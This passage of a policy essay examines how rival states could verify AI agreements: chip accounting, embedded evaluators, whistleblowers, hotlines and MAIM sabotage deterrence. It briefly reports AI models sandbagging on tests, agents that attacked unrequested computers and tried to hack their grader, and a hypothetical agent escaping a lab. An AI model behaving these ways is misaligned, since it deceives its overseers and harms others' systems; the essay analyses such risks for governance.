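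A model can also score below its ability on a test, which researchers call sandbagging, and its developer might train it to do so. *Verification for International AI Governance* lists sandbagging among the open problems in testing models. An examiner who could read a model's inner workings might catch it, but in 2025 the UN Scientific Advisory Board judged the methods for doing this inadequate for proving anything to another party.

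Even a perfect test would apply only to the models a state submitted, and a state could submit a harmless model and keep a stronger one. To rule that out, the verifier has to account for the chips that could have trained a hidden model. Tests could therefore replace FLOP as the basis of the rules, but the parties would still need chip inspections to know they had tested every model.

### Evaluators inside the companies

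Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes that every frontier company give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same continuing access as its employees. The evaluators would report incidents, check that the company was keeping its safety commitments and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei calls this the key step in making it possible to verify any promise to slow down, and compares the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that they could check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts".

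Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that the company had begun working with evaluators by November and that a White House accord had recommended similar steps across the industry.

Such evaluators could learn things that a power meter can't record, such as what the next training run is for and whether staff are worried about a test result. They could also compare a cluster's schedule with the projects they knew about, which would make declared chips much harder to misuse. But a government that wanted a secret project would put it in a building without evaluators, so inspectors would still have to count chips to find out whether such a building might exist.

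The access that makes evaluators useful to a domestic regulator would be dangerous to give a rival. An American evaluator with an employee's access to a Chinese developer could learn its training methods, and a Chinese evaluator could do the same at a developer in California. Amodei doesn't propose that rivals admit each other's evaluators, and the essay treats coordination with authoritarian governments as a separate step, to take "to the extent this is possible". If each country admitted only its own evaluators and sent the other their conclusions, each would have to take the other's word for the results.

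Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifying government could reduce the risk of spying by hiring citizens of third countries, or that the parties could do so by using AI agents as auditors. Unlike a fixed test, an agent can follow up on what it finds, and its operators can erase its memory afterwards. In 2025 it was unclear when agents would be capable and reliable enough for this work. They have become far more capable since, but Amodei's September essay describes an incident in which agents attacked computers nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the system grading them. A government would want much stronger evidence of good behaviour before it let an agent read its secrets and rule on its compliance.

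### Whistleblowers and signs of use

Whistleblowers are the most independent alternative, because someone who works on a secret project can report it even if inspectors don't know where its chips are. Baker and colleagues expect human sources to remain useful even if a cheat could train a model on thousands of consumer devices. Chip inspections would fail in that case, but the cheat would probably need many accomplices.

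They also describe how staff could report a violation while under surveillance. The prover would regularly send all relevant employees to a building that the verifier controls. Every visit would last the same length of time, so that nobody outside could tell who had reported a violation. Inside, employees could read the declarations about their own work and say whether these were true.

Rewards for informants work well in domestic regulation. The US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded whistleblowers $600 million in 2023. Since awards are 10 to 30 per cent of the fines, the tips led to at least $2 billion in fines. But the law protected those informants, and it probably wouldn't protect a person who exposed a secret state project.

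The verifier's chance of hearing about a project also depends heavily on how many people know about it. If each person had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it within a year, the verifier would have a 94 per cent chance of hearing about a project with a team of 287, but only 18 per cent with a team of 20. A careful government would also choose people less likely than average to talk. *Verification for International AI Governance* considers such methods too unreliable to support an agreement on their own, though states could set them up quickly.

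A verifier could also watch how a rival uses AI, by testing public models and looking for unexplained advances in the rival's economy, science or armed forces. Baker and colleagues warn that these signs may appear only after an AI system has caused harm or given its owner an unfair advantage. They may not appear for a while if the rival uses the system only for more AI research, the use that supporters of pacing fear most. It would also be hard to tell whether an advance came from a forbidden model, a permitted one or ordinary human work.

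### Agreements that need less checking

Rival states can cooperate on AI without any of these methods if they agree on something less demanding than a limit. *Verification for International AI Governance* estimates which kinds of agreements states could verify.

| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025 | Verifiable after five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
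| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI weapons | To a very limited extent | To a limited extent |

An incident hotline needs even less verification. If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory and attacked computers in both countries, Beijing would have a reason to warn Washington, which might otherwise mistake the attack for a deliberate one. Beijing might stay silent if the warning would expose a secret project, but Washington would then be no worse off than without a hotline. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst interviewed by The Indian Express in September, considers incident reports, uncontrollable agents and misuse by non-state groups the most practical subjects for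 the new official talks.

The two countries could also pass similar laws without a treaty. According to Zhao, the AI safety framework that China updated in September also covers models that deceive evaluators or break out of tests, and recommends that developers check safety during training. The framework is only guidance. China's binding rules let regulators inspect training data and algorithms, but they apply to companies that offer AI services to the public, so they would seem not to cover a model that a laboratory kept for its own use. The rules also don't give independent evaluators a continuing role inside developers.

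A government may adopt such rules whatever its rival does, because it doesn't want to lose control of its own systems. The same motive supports joint safety research. IFP wants countries with national AI institutes to work together on guidelines for automated AI research and on the techniques needed for verification. But a serious limit requires a state to give up an advantage that its rival might then take, and none of these measures would make it do that.

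Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, calls for a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, and argues that it would not depend on trust. But Wagman accepts that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. Each side would therefore still need evidence that the other had applied the brakes.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

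Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states could restrain each other by force instead. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate the world with superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project before it succeeded, by cyberattack or, if necessary, with missiles. Because each state would expect this, none would try. States would not need to sign a treaty or admit inspectors.

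The rivals would still need to know when to attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives four reasons why they might not. Chips and data centres are incomplete signs of progress. A breakthrough might come too quickly for spies to report, or from work scattered over many laboratories and sites. Spies able to discover a rival's progress could also steal its methods, which would increase tension.

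The article warns that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and sabotage it. It might also miss a new model design that mattered more than the chips. Suppose one large AI project in twenty is a bid for dominance, and spies recognise 90 per cent of these but mistake 5 per cent of ordinary projects for them. Slightly more than half of their alarms would be false. A false alarm could start a war under MAIM, whereas under a treaty it leads to an inspection.

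The sabotage proposal does not need a treaty, but it also depends on compute. The obvious targets are data centres, since an attacker cannot bomb an algorithm, and the attacker needs to know exactly where they are. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest building data centres in remote areas, where an attack would not kill civilians. But a state that expected an attack would have a strong reason to hide its most important chips. Declaring them to inspectors would in effect give the attacker a list of targets, so a serious threat of sabotage could make verified limits harder to agree.

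MAIM might still deter a project too large to hide, and it could support a treaty by making cheating riskier. But it is a poor substitute for verification because it requires much of the same information, which each side would have to gather by spying.

### Objections to relying on compute

Compute may be the wrong thing to verify even if it is the easiest to measure. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, who favour monitoring through chips, point out that there is no mature science for predicting what an AI system will be able to do after a given amount of training. A verifier therefore can't base the interval between inspections on breakout time, as nuclear inspectors do. Sastry and colleagues accept that some small AI systems, such as specialised military ones, could pose major risks that compute rules would miss.

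AI Frontiers cites R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 surprised senior American officials, partly because it had cost so much less than American models. But DeepSeek built R1 on V3, and a full account of the company's chips would have revealed V3's training run, though not how good R1 would be.

Inspectors can therefore use compute to decide where to look, even when it is a poor measure of danger, and the parties can then apply whatever tests they have agreed on. This answers the objection as long as dangerous work needs many chips. It doesn't justify any particular FLOP limit, and it doesn't protect against a dangerous system small enough to train on a few machines.

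Relying on compute might also delay better methods. Governments could spend years building chip registries and put off work on tests and defences, and officials tend to keep a numerical threshold once it is in law. No study has measured this effect. Heim and Wiblin discussed the danger in 2023, when they thought compute controls might remain workable for only a decade or two. They thought governments would then have to rely on superior AI systems to guard against everyone else's, which they found more terrifying than reassuring. Algorithms have improved so quickly since 2023 that two decades now looks optimistic.

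Some of the work on verifying compute would still be useful if states later verified something else instead. Jointly trusted facilities and methods for testing secret models would help to check any rule about AI, whatever triggers the check, but chip registries and location checks would not. A government worried about delay could give priority to the tools with more than one use.

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* raises a political objection too, arguing that compute governance began as a way to prevent anyone from misusing advanced AI and became a way to hold back China. It says this has blocked an international safety regime, which can't work without China. That now looks overstated, since the American and Chinese governments agreed to open an AI dialogue while the chip controls stayed in place. But Chinese officials have good reason to ask whether a proposal to count their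 chips is a new form of the same policy. Equal access to American data centres would be the most convincing answer.

### Irreplaceable, or only hard to replace

Nobody has shown that compute is irreplaceable. The comparison covers only methods that exist or that someone has described, and a new method could change the result. A reliable lie detector, for example, would let inspectors ask officials about secret projects. Baker and colleagues mention such a detector but don't recommend developing one, because governments could abuse it. AI auditors that both sides trusted could make much closer inspections acceptable.

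The evidence suggests that compute will be hard to replace soon. Most of the alternatives can't show that a state has declared everything unless someone also accounts for its chips. The others rely on informants, guesses about what researchers are doing, or effects that may appear too late. States should use several alternatives together, but no one has yet shown that any combination would deter a determined government by itself.

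Whether states need to verify compute depends on the agreement. They don't need to for a hotline or joint research. To verify a promise not to train certain large models, inspectors need some account of the chips, at least with today's methods. They also need to know what the chips did and what the resulting models can do.

The lack of a substitute does not guarantee that verifying compute will keep working. If a few dozen chips became enough to build a dangerous system, governments would have no way to verify a ban. They would have to depend mainly on informants and on defences against systems they had failed to prevent.
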